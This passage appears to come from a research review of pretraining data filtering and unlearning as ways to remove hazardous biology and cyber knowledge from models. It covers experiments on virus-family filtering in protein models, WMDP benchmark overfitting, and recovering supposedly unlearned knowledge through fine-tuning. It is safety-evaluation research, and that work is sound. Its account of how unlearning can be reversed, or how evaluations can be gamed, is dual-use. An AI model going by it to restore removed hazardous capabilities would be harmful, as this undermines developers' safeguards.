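The prediction formula also assumes that deleting an example has the same effect however many others are deleted. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect when they deleted a random 1% of the training data, but less accurate when they deleted a random 20%. A filter deletes the highest-scoring examples, which probably resemble one another more than random examples do, so the predictions may be less accurate for a filter.

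If repeated facts about a tested topic remained in the training data, the score would stay high, so a developer would notice and could delete more text. The developer could not use the score to detect the same problem on untested topics.

### When attribution is worth using

The main argument for attribution is that it can find harmful text that no keyword list would catch. A guide in everyday language would get a high score if it helped the model answer the questions, and so would a passage on general laboratory technique that a classifier had learned to treat as harmless. Attribution can also pick out single tokens, and Rathi and Radford cite this line of research as an inspiration for their token filter.

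Paulo and colleagues tested the argument on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, while their influence function did so only 91.7% of the time. Even so, removing the examples that the influence function ranked highest produced slightly less misalignment than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. The text that looks most harmful therefore doesn't always change the model most.

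The rankings are hard to reuse across models. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between rankings from repeated runs of the same model, but much lower and sometimes negative correlations between different models. Filtering with another model's scores still worked, though generally less well. A developer who saves money by scoring documents with a small model might therefore lose much of the benefit when using those scores to filter data for a large one.

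Attribution can start from targets other than the outcome benchmark. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) ranks training data by its influence on a collection of unsafe outputs, although harmless words in long outputs can obscure the signal. A wider range of targets should also help. In the BETR study, Core performance stayed flat as the number of targeted Noncore benchmarks rose from one to five, then improved steadily with more. *DsDm* (2024), an earlier study of data selection, also reports large gains on unseen tasks when the targets resemble the tasks expected in real use.

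A low hazard score is good evidence about the wider hazard only if its questions cover topics that were not used to rank the training data. With WMDP, a developer could rank the data using questions from five of the six biology topics, delete the top-ranked text, retrain and test on the sixth, then repeat this for each topic. If the score on viral vectors fell by ten points when questions on that topic were used to rank the data, but by three when they were not, the other seven points would come from fitting the filter to the topic.

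## What filtering some topics does to adjacent ones

A filter built around five biology topics can weaken a model's knowledge of a sixth if the model would have learned part of the sixth from the deleted text. A narrow filter then protects against more hazards than it was designed for, but without such overlap the model keeps almost all its knowledge of any hazard the designers left out. Several teams have removed some subjects from training data and tested the model on neighbouring ones, mostly using harmless subjects in place of weapons knowledge.

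### Virus families as topics

The experiment with the cleanest labels uses proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, then tested the models on different viruses.

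Public databases record which virus a protein comes from, which family the virus belongs to and which hosts that family infects. The team could therefore say exactly which proteins belonged to a topic, without keywords or a classifier that might fit the test. They built four nested filters, from widest to narrowest:

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
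| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and non-viral proteins that resemble them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

They also defined tier 4 (the human-infecting viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens) and tier 5 (influenza A), but used these two only for testing.

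For the tests, the team sorted viral proteins into five non-overlapping groups called shells. Each shell contains the proteins in one tier that are not in the next narrower tier. The first shell contains proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, and the fifth contains proteins from influenza A. The team set aside 5,161 viral sequences across the shells, deleted near-copies of them from the training data, and added 3,000 non-viral sequences for comparison.

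The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size up to 650 million, the team trained one model with each filter and one without. At 3 billion, they had the resources to train only the tier 0, tier 1 and unfiltered models. They trained each model with a single random seed, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

The main measure is the model's loss on the hidden amino acids, measured in nats. When the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the probability the model assigns to the right amino acid typically falls by about 10%.

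At 650 million parameters, the two narrow filters mainly affected the families they removed. A model trained without human-infecting families was worse at predicting proteins from those families, but its predictions for other virus families changed little. Loss rose for some of the remaining families, but the largest rises were in families with few test sequences, where chance errors are biggest. Maiwald and colleagues infer that controls on data about particular pathogens might have little effect on a model's performance on other pathogens.

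### Dependence in one direction

Removing all viral proteins from the training data also barely affected the models' performance on non-viral proteins, where the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

However, the models also learned a good deal about viruses from non-viral proteins. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.173 nats. Also removing the 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones raised it by another 0.086 nats, about half as much. In the smallest model, this second removal made no measurable difference.

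The sizes of the two groups probably explain much of this asymmetry. Viral proteins make up less than 1% of the data, so a model can learn general patterns of protein structure without them and apply those patterns to viruses. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's fitness (how well it does its job) more than predictions of how they affect its stability. Stability depends more on physical principles common to all proteins, which the models could still learn from non-viral data.

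Removing the non-viral relatives weakened the models on viruses without measurably harming them on other proteins. But the second result is an average over 3,000 non-viral proteins, which is a poor test of harm on the relatives themselves, since they make up about 4% of the non-viral data. If the test sample contains them in the same proportion, a rise of 0.1 nats on each would raise the average by only 0.004 nats, within the range that the team treats as no change.

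### One family behind the average

The average can mislead in the same way about viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins, the loss of the 650-million-parameter model on viral sequences rose by 0.125 nats, but the rise was very uneven:

| Shell | Test sequences | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
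| Other eukaryote-infecting families | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human-infecting families | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Listed pathogens, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The filter deleted every shell completely, but one shell accounted for more than four-fifths of the measured effect. The shells of listed pathogens and influenza A, which a biosecurity specialist would worry about most, together accounted for less than 6%.

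Most of the effect comes from one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Retroviridae accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The next largest share, 6.6%, came from Picornaviridae, which includes poliovirus.

Retroviridae made up 926 of the 5,161 test sequences, or 18%. If its share of the rise was the same over the whole test set, the loss rose by about 0.75 nats on retroviral sequences and by about 0.05 on all the others. The model's typical probability for the right amino acid fell by about half on retroviruses and by 5% elsewhere. With the same two models, the reported average rise of 0.173 nats would have been about 0.08 if retroviruses had made up 5% of the test set, and about 0.33 if they had made up 40%.

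Predictions of mutation effects follow the same pattern. ProteinGym is a collection of laboratory experiments, each measuring the effects of many mutations on one protein. A model ranks the mutations, and its score is the rank correlation with the measured results, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Maiwald and colleagues used 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score on those 31 by 0.124.

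| Family | Experiments | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (dengue, Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (viruses of bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral experiments | 31 | −0.124 |

Retroviridae was the only family for which the team could be confident that the score had fallen, because three experiments are too few to tell whether it fell for Flaviviridae. Six experiments on one family produced just over half of the total fall, and without them the average fall would have been 0.072. The headline figure overstates the fall for influenza almost sevenfold.

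A small fall may mean that the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose, rather than that the filter left the knowledge in place. In the two largest models, the families that lost most tended to be those the unfiltered model predicted best, and it predicted retroviruses better than any other family. The team had also deleted close relatives of 917 further influenza A proteins from all the training data, so even the unfiltered model had less influenza data to learn from. A developer needs both models' scores on each topic, not just the difference between them, to tell whether a filter failed or had nothing to remove.

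### A second benchmark

Fine-tuning on the deleted sequences restored the lost performance with little compute. The team also tried fine-tuning on data that the filter would have allowed. They took the largest model trained with the tier 0 filter, trained it further on 122 of ProteinGym's non-viral experiments, and tested it on 18 held-out viral experiments from ProteinGym.

Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning it without any viral proteins closed 63% of that gap. This suggests that training on a neighbouring topic could restore much of the missing ability.

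The team repeated the test on EVEREST, a benchmark containing only experiments on viral proteins. They kept the 16 experiments that were absent from ProteinGym and whose proteins were unlike any viral protein they had used in a parallel fine-tuning run. On these, the same training closed 33% of the gap, little more than half the first figure. The 33% is a rough estimate because the 16 experiments cover just five groups of related proteins.

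Both percentages compare the fine-tuned filtered model with an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. Some of the improvement came from practice at ranking mutations, which also helps an unfiltered model. The same training raised the unfiltered model's score by about 0.05 on ProteinGym and 0.02 on EVEREST. Measured against this fine-tuned version, the filtered model closed about 22% of its gap on ProteinGym and 20% on EVEREST. Permitted data restored roughly a fifth of the missing ability, and much of the rest of the 63% came from practice with ProteinGym's kind of task.

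### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Viruses can be sorted by family tree, but text has no equivalent, so whoever writes the labels decides where a topic ends. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They defined medicine mostly by the topics in three sets of medical exam questions, which they then used as tests. Their definition includes virology, immunology and human physiology but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare, which most people would call medical subjects.

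The researchers labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One language model described each feature in words, and another classified about 600 of them as medical based on those descriptions. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on all the training text.

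Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier flagged. Loss masking leaves a flagged token in the context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so it never appears in the model's input. Removal worked better and produced the 7,000-fold setback in medical knowledge described earlier. Deleting whole documents set the largest model back only about 30-fold.

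The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the documents therefore also removed a lot of non-medical text, including some biology.

The tests and the labels come largely from the same sources. The exams had defined the topic. The team measured prediction on medical and biological research papers from PubMed and bioRxiv, which also supplied training documents for the classifier, and used their labelling method to remove off-topic tokens from those test papers. The most independent test is a set of health questions that ordinary people search for. On these questions, the model trained with token removal gave answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, or worse.

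The slight drop in biology exam scores after token filtering could have two causes. The filter deleted immunology and human physiology, which are part of biology, and this may explain some of the drop. The rest may be spillover, in which training on less medical text made the model worse at other parts of biology. The experiment can't separate the two because the filter's labels overlap with biology.

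Psychiatry and public health, which were left out of the definition, would make a better test of adjacent knowledge. They are close to the filtered topics, and the choice of exams had not led to their being filtered. But the exam results for other subjects are grouped only into biology, other sciences and everything else, so they don't show how the model did on either subject. If the model still knew plenty about psychiatry, its near-chance scores on two of the medical exams would overstate how much medicine it had lost.

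Token filtering is more precise than document filtering, so it keeps more useful text, but it also keeps more text on hazards that nobody labelled, some of which a document filter would have deleted by accident. As filters become more precise, it matters more whether their designers listed the right topics.

### Wikipedia's subject labels

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from English Wikipedia and directly measured the effect on nearby subjects. They used an existing 64-topic Wikipedia classifier to label each article with only its highest-scoring topic, and trained models with 254 million parameters. Biology made up 3.7% of the text.

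The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the wide one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The models had not seen the test articles, but the classifier used for filtering had also labeled those. If it had labeled an article on bacterial genetics as medicine, the narrow filter would have kept it, and similar test articles would have counted as medicine. The results therefore apply to biology as the classifier labeled it.

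To compare losses across subjects, the team converted them into computing power. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 5% of the computing power. A negative penalty means filtering helped.

| Filter | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |

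Filtering out biology hardly affected adjacent topics, and biology itself changed little when those topics were filtered out too. By the usual interpretation, spillover from biology was therefore 7%.

The 7% drop in medicine, chemistry and environment probably understates the effect of removing biology. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so text on the remaining subjects replaced the deleted articles. Culture, geography and history gained 10% from the extra training. Medicine, chemistry and environment also received extra training, and should have gained about as much if they didn't depend on biology. The effect of removing biology was therefore closer to 17 points, which is noticeable but still far below the 95% penalty on biology itself.

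The wide filter gained little compared with tier 0 in the protein experiment, perhaps because the teams chose the neighbouring material differently. Maiwald and colleagues picked non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. The wide Wikipedia filter removed whole subjects, including articles on mountains and industrial chemicals that could have taught a model little biology.

The penalties also depend on the loss, which averages over every word. Shilov and colleagues warn that their models were too small for tests such as WMDP, and that loss may not reflect what a model can do, so a 95% penalty doesn't mean the model would fail 95% of the biology questions it could otherwise have answered.

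### Labels from the source of a document

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) labelled text by its source. The virology text was a set of papers from Europe PMC, a biomedical archive. The cybersecurity text came from three computing sections of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and the nuclear physics text came from arXiv and a US Department of Energy archive. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, a rare programming language. Everything else, mostly educational web pages and ordinary code, counted as general text. The tests used held-out documents from the same sources.

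Labels like these separate documents by type as well as by subject. A web page about viruses counts as general text, so the training data for a model trained "without virology" may include many such pages. The team added other arXiv papers, converted in the same way, to the general text so that differences in format would not be mistaken for differences in knowledge. This is a better control for cybersecurity than for virology, because biomedical papers have conventions of their own.

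In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the team kept virology and removed the other three specialist subjects, which were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Performance on virology and general text stayed close to that of unfiltered models at every size. But the removed subjects are only distantly related to virology, so the result is little evidence of what happens between subjects as close as two families of viruses.

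As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones in knowledge of the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on a specialist subject mainly by learning ordinary language, which they can get from any text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from facts found only in the specialist papers. In a few example sentences the team examined, the loss had risen on words such as "viral" and "fission" but hardly at all on ordinary vocabulary.

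Removal was much less effective when the topics were alike. In another experiment, the team used short children's stories labeled with 48 topics and removed some of four topics, which included alien encounters and deadlines. On the removed topics, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model with 78% of the training. The figure for biology on Wikipedia is about 5%, though the two teams calculated it differently. A model can learn most of what it needs for a story about a deadline from other stories, whereas articles on geography contain little cell biology.

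A further experiment gives some evidence of spillover to general text. At 400 million parameters, a model trained with all the specialist papers removed performed on general text like an unfiltered model with 92% of the training. When the team hid half the labels, so that the filter missed half the specialist papers, the figure was 99%. They attributed the difference to transfer, meaning the papers helped the model with other text too. But in their 800-million-parameter models, general performance averaged 99% even with complete labels, so transfer may not be the explanation.

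### Local effects and wider protection

On an optimistic view of spillover, a filter aimed at WMDP's topics would also weaken a model on neighbouring hazards, because dangerous subjects share methods and concepts. The filter would then reduce hazards beyond its listed topics, and low WMDP scores would be reasonable evidence about hazards that WMDP doesn't cover.

In most of the measurements, however, filtering a topic had limited effects on adjacent ones. The narrow protein filters had little effect on the remaining virus families, removing biology from Wikipedia did limited damage to its neighbours, and removing medicine removed only a little biology knowledge. The hypothetical filter used earlier to explain the coverage gap removed 90% of the main topic and 10% of the neglected one. Computing-power penalties of 95% on biology and 7% (or perhaps 17%) on its neighbours suggest that such a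 contrast is realistic, although these penalties don't directly measure the loss of correct answers.

The protein results also suggest why filtering out one small hazard might do little to protect against another. The viral topics depended on the much larger body of non-viral proteins, which depended very little on them. By analogy, two small hazards in biology may each depend more on ordinary laboratory science than on each other. Deleting papers about one would then leave a model with the papers on the other and the general science needed to understand them.

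When two hazards draw on the same knowledge, a filter can also be less effective, because any remaining text on one helps the model with the other. The stories are an extreme case, in which the models learned most of what they needed for the removed topics from the permitted ones.

A filter that deletes too much, such as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, probably protects against other hazards too, but by deleting text about them directly. True spillover would weaken a model even on hazards whose text was still in the training data.

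None of the four studies measured a second dangerous subject that the filter had missed, except in the sense that some virus families are more dangerous than others. The text studies tested adjacent subjects that the filter was meant to preserve, such as biology, and counted a small effect on them as a success, but the same effect on a neglected hazard would be a failure. A filter can't preserve a model's knowledge of useful adjacent subjects and weaken its knowledge of dangerous ones unless someone has distinguished between them.

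### From proteins to text

Filtering text might affect adjacent topics more than filtering protein sequences does. A protein sequence describes one molecule, but a single review article can discuss several viruses and explain a method that works on all of them, so deleting it would affect all of those topics. Language models can also apply a principle stated in one document to a case described in another. The protein models in these experiments only predicted amino acids and could not be asked to reason from a general rule.

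The data also differ. Maiwald and colleagues used a database that keeps one representative of each cluster of similar proteins, so deleting a family removed most of what the model could have learned about it. Web text repeats the same facts in many documents, so a filter can easily leave a copy behind. This makes text filtering less effective on its target, but it also makes spillover less likely, because the model can still learn facts that neighbouring topics rely on from the remaining copies.

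Labelling mistakes make the text results harder to interpret. If a text filter makes a model worse at a neighbouring subject, the model may have relied on the deleted topic to learn that subject, or the filter may have deleted documents about that subject by mistake. The second explanation is unlikely when protein data is filtered by virus family. The narrow protein filters therefore give the best evidence that effects can be local, but that evidence comes from one type of model at sizes up to 650 million parameters.

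Larger models might behave differently, but the evidence so far doesn't settle in which direction. The trend Roland and colleagues found suggests that specialist knowledge becomes more separate as models grow, because a larger share of it comes from specialist documents. In the protein models, however, the benefit for viruses of training on their non-viral relatives grew with size, from nothing measurable at 8 million parameters to 0.086 nats at 3 billion. Both could be true if larger models make better use of closely related material while gaining relatively less from everything else.

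## What unlearning research found about the same questions

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model after it has been trained. Much of the unlearning work on dangerous knowledge uses the same WMDP corpora and questions as the filtering studies. Researchers run a method on the forget corpus, then measure how far the model's score on the questions drops.

Unlearning experiments need far less compute than filtering experiments because they don't require pretraining a model. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) needed 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers have therefore been able to look for overfitting more often in unlearning than in filtering, and some of what they found also applies to filters.

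### Losing knowledge and learning to fail

One common method, gradient difference, trains a model to get worse at predicting the forget text while staying good at predicting other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues released with WMDP, pushes some of the numbers that the model computes internally towards random values when it reads forget text, and keeps them where they were when it reads other text.

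Both methods train the model to fail on text that resembles the forget corpus. The model may lose the knowledge, or it may learn to recognise the subject and fail on it while the knowledge remains in its parameters. Filtering doesn't create the second possibility, because a filtered model is only trained to predict text. If it can't answer a question about a virus, it usually learned too little from its training text.

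Unlearning with RMU can also suppress harmless knowledge. In results that Thaker and colleagues reprint from the WMDP paper, RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell by only one point, but accuracy on its virology exam fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. That exam consists of general questions, so the model lost access to harmless virology as well.

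### Changing one wrong answer

Thaker and colleagues showed in October 2024 that a small change to a question can make such a model fail. They took MMLU questions, removed those containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new answer might have been right, and replaced one random wrong answer in each of the rest with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term occurs often in the forget corpus. The change should make a question about algebra slightly easier, and the original model's accuracy did generally rise. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by almost 30 points in college biology, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than chance in every category they tested.

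A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), found that this weakness depends on the unlearning method. They replaced a wrong answer in MMLU questions with a random term from a longer list of words typical of the forget corpus. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy for gradient ascent and three other methods changed by less than two points and mostly rose. The researchers suggest that those methods directly lower the probability of the listed terms, which makes the substituted answer easier to reject.

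They also asked two questions at once, one from WMDP and one on a harmless subject such as number theory. For all five methods, the measured overlap in wording between the answer to the harmless question and the original model's answer was 69% to 84% lower than when they asked that question alone. They give no matching figure for the original model. Its second answer may also get shorter when it answers two questions, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with unlearning.

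A filtered model should pass the SARS-CoV-2 test, since nothing in its training taught it to fail when the name appears. But another *BLUR* example does apply to filters. Botulinum toxin is both a potential weapon and the active ingredient of Botox, so a question about Botox for migraine concerns both the hazard and ordinary medicine. A blocklist that contains the toxin's name could remove the medical articles too. Exams that never mention hazardous substances would not detect this damage, whether the developer removed the knowledge by filtering or by unlearning.

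### Methods built around the test

Thaker and colleagues also surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public reading list. Of these, 82% measured success with one set of questions a model should fail and another it should still answer. WMDP and TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, together appeared in 31% of the papers. The WMDP paper warns against relying on its questions alone, but the survey cites four papers that did.

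They argue that benchmarks of this kind encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test. A method that screens users' questions works best if its designers know what the questions look like, and without a held-out set they can learn that only from the test itself. On TOFU, the team simply searched each question and answer for the invented authors' names and refused to answer when one appeared. This caught at least 99.7% of the questions it should have caught and blocked none of the others. But a blocklist made from the test's vocabulary would be of little use against someone who described an author without naming them.

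Their other example is a method called ECO, which used a classifier to spot dangerous questions and then scrambled them before they reached the model. Its designers trained the classifier on the benchmark questions instead of the forget corpus. It separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly, but it did so by relying on a sentence naming the subject, which the testing software puts before each question. Many MMLU subjects have "college" in their names, while WMDP's don't. When Thaker and colleagues removed that sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance.

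They had the opposite problem when they trained a classifier on the WMDP corpora. The classifier did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of question apart, probably because scientific papers look so unlike exam questions. They then trained on half the questions, with the results described earlier. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a related difficulty, especially in biology. It attributes this to forget and retain corpora that differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are, which lets a method meet its training objective by using those differences and then fail on the questions. The researchers made new forget and retain data that were more alike.

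A filter's classifier could take the same shortcut and learn to recognise a style of paper. It would then do well on other papers from the corpora and badly on web pages about the same hazard. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote forget papers as lectures, articles and exams, which should help, but they did not rewrite most of their harmless examples. The finding about this shortcut applies to filters more directly than any other in this literature, because it concerns the classifier and its training data, regardless of how the developer uses the classifier's output.

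Some researchers still train on the questions they use for scoring. *EvoMU* (2026), which describes an automated search for better unlearning objectives, uses WMDP's biology questions as the text to forget, then measures success by the drop in accuracy on the same questions. A model could do well on this measure by learning to avoid 1,273 particular answers. The nearest equivalent in filtering is to rank training documents by their effect on the questions used to score the filter.

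### Recovering facts that a model seemed to have lost

A low score can mean that a model has lost a fact or that it no longer expresses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then split the facts into two sets, T and V, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. Learning the facts in T can't teach the model the facts in V, so if its accuracy on V recovers, those facts must still have been in its parameters.

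The original WMDP questions were unsuitable because several can depend on the same piece of information and others test skills, so Deeb and Roger made a reduced version with less overlap. They also used datasets of historical dates and MMLU questions. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. They tested RMU, gradient difference, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They ran the unlearning on plain sentences and used multiple-choice questions only for retraining and testing, to keep the methods from merely fitting a question format.

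They report a recovery rate:

**recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining**

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it doesn't correct for chance. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's accuracy above guessing. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. But even 79% means most of the knowledge had survived.

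The MMLU result is the most relevant to topic overlap. T consisted of four groups of subjects and V of a fifth, chosen to share little information with them. Retraining on the four groups restored performance on the fifth. Unlearning had apparently made the model generally tend to answer wrongly, which retraining on a few hundred questions about other subjects could undo.

Hu, Kale and colleagues found similar evidence by training unlearned models on small amounts of text that did not contain the answers to the test questions, then measuring how much the models' answers overlapped with the original model's. The overlap was 0.12 after gradient ascent on the WMDP corpora. The further training raised it to 0.31 with text loosely related to the forgotten subject, 0.17 with general college biology, and 0.15 with 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler.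 Filler can't teach biology, so the last, small rise must come from undoing the suppression, though part of it may reflect more fluent sentences rather than recovered facts.

Tests like these can also make unlearning look less successful than it was. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of them give the model so much new information that they may re-teach what it had lost. The paper also finds that results vary a good deal between tasks, and concludes that current tests may both overstate and understate success. Deeb and Roger guard against re-teaching by keeping the facts they retrain on (T) independent of the facts they test (V). As a check, they took a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others reached only 31.2%.

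The 88% figure should not apply to filters. Filtering doesn't train a model to fail, so further training has no such habit to undo, and facts the model never saw can't come back when it learns unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one after training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, whereas Deeb and Roger needed 628 questions to restore most of what their models seemed to have lost.

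The test could still be useful for filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model kept more than half of its above-chance score on multiple-choice questions but none on cloze questions. If the model has fragments of knowledge that it seldom expresses, training it on some WMDP facts should raise its cloze score on other, independent facts by more than the same training would for a model without such fragments. But both sets of facts would come from WMDP, so the result wouldn't show whether the model knows about hazards that WMDP leaves out.

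### Unlearning with 5% of the forget corpus

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, asked how much forget text a method needs. (A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole.) They ran RMU and a second method, NPO, which trains a model to treat the forget text as examples of bad output, on random samples of the forget set. These are the resulting accuracies on WMDP, where lower is better and 25% is chance:

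| Forget text used | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| All | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

The differences between the last two rows are mostly within the variation between random samples. Choosing the 5% with more elaborate methods made little difference. But small samples needed more passes. RMU normally goes through the forget text once, but with 1% of it the team needed more than 70 passes to match the full set. In some cases, models unlearned with a small sample also recovered the knowledge sooner when the team later trained them on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics.

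To explain the result, Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words in each sample most relevant to biosecurity, deleted the rest, and ran RMU on the resulting word lists. After 300 passes, this had most of the effect that the full text had. They conclude that a few important words may drive unlearning, and that the benchmark's tasks or scoring may be surprisingly simple. They also suspect that the forget documents repeat one another, and expect the effect would shrink if the documents were independent.

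The experiment is only weak evidence that WMDP's questions cover a very narrow range of topics, because a random 5% of the corpus keeps roughly the same mix of topics as the whole. In a corpus of 24,453 papers, a topic with 1% of the papers would still have about 12 in the sample. Unlearning from papers on viral vectors alone and testing on the other five biology headings would measure breadth much better.

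Another possible explanation is that the methods are blunt. When the team asked the models to continue passages from the forget corpus, the models produced strings of symbols or repeated "were" and "and". A model in that state would fail almost any question containing the relevant vocabulary, whether the test was broad or narrow.

If thousands of papers contain the same facts, an unlearning method can learn what to suppress from a few of them, but a filter that deleted only those few would leave the facts in the rest. Removing a random 5% of the forget papers from the training data would probably change the score very little.

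The result may still apply to filter design. A blocklist made from 5% of O'Brien and colleagues' 15,231 seed papers, about 760, might flag nearly the same documents as the full list. A developer could check this without training a model. If it did, most of the seed papers would be adding little breadth, and the developer could replace many of them with papers on hazards that WMDP doesn't cover.

Seed text may not need to come from WMDP. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compares the official forget corpora with artificial text written in the style of textbooks. The artificial text worked nearly as well for unlearning as the official corpora, and sometimes better, while collections made by keyword filtering gave more variable results. So an unlearning method can lower the WMDP score without access to the papers behind the questions. Filters made from independent text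 might also lower it, which would give developers less reason to use the forget corpus as seed documents.

### Questions close to the benchmark

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on neighbouring topics. They reduced WMDP's 1,273 biology questions to 584 topics and ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles for each. For influenza B virus, the first ten include influenza A, and articles ranked between 50 and 100 include rhinovirus, a cause of colds. Articles ranked beyond 500 are unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions on each article, 352,961 in total.

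Rinberg and colleagues put these questions to versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had made with eight unlearning methods. Accuracy was lowest on questions close to the WMDP topics and, for nearly all the methods, rose on more distant ones. With gradient difference and TAR, it stayed low even on distant subjects. The models also did much worse on the WMDP questions themselves than on questions about immediately neighboring topics. The researchers call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and warn that someone who saw only the WMDP score might think a model had unlearned a whole concept.

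The size of this gap is uncertain because the two kinds of question differ in more than topic. Experts wrote WMDP's questions, while a language model wrote the others from encyclopedia articles. The right answer is C in 44.1% of the generated questions, so a broken model that happened to favour C could score well without relevant knowledge. The team point out that question quality did not vary with distance in a study with human volunteers, but that study compared generated questions only with one another. The gap was also considerably smaller when the team measured distance by similarity of meaning instead of rank.

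The team's explanation is that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings. A filter can fit the wording of a question only by deleting the paper the question came from. The filtering experiments on virus families and Wikipedia subjects are therefore a better guide to how far a filter's effects spread. The RippleBench questions would work equally well on a pair of filtered and unfiltered models, and comparing the two would cancel out much of the bias towards C.

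A model can also infer a deleted fact from related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether models still hold facts that imply the forgotten one, and concludes that unlearning methods are often much less effective than they appear. The experiment with the unnamed city suggests that filters have the same problem. A test made only of direct questions could miss it in both unlearning and filtering.

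A test that uses only one question format could also mislead. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to judge whether a capability is gone.

### When the corpus misses the questions

All the problems so far come from methods and tests that are too closely matched, but Hu, Rostami and colleagues had the opposite problem with their method, SHRED. It finds the words in a forget document that were hardest for the model to predict, such as names and technical terms, and trains the model to stop producing them. SHRED did well on four other benchmarks but lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points. The researchers suspected that the forget corpus did not contain the material the questions cover.

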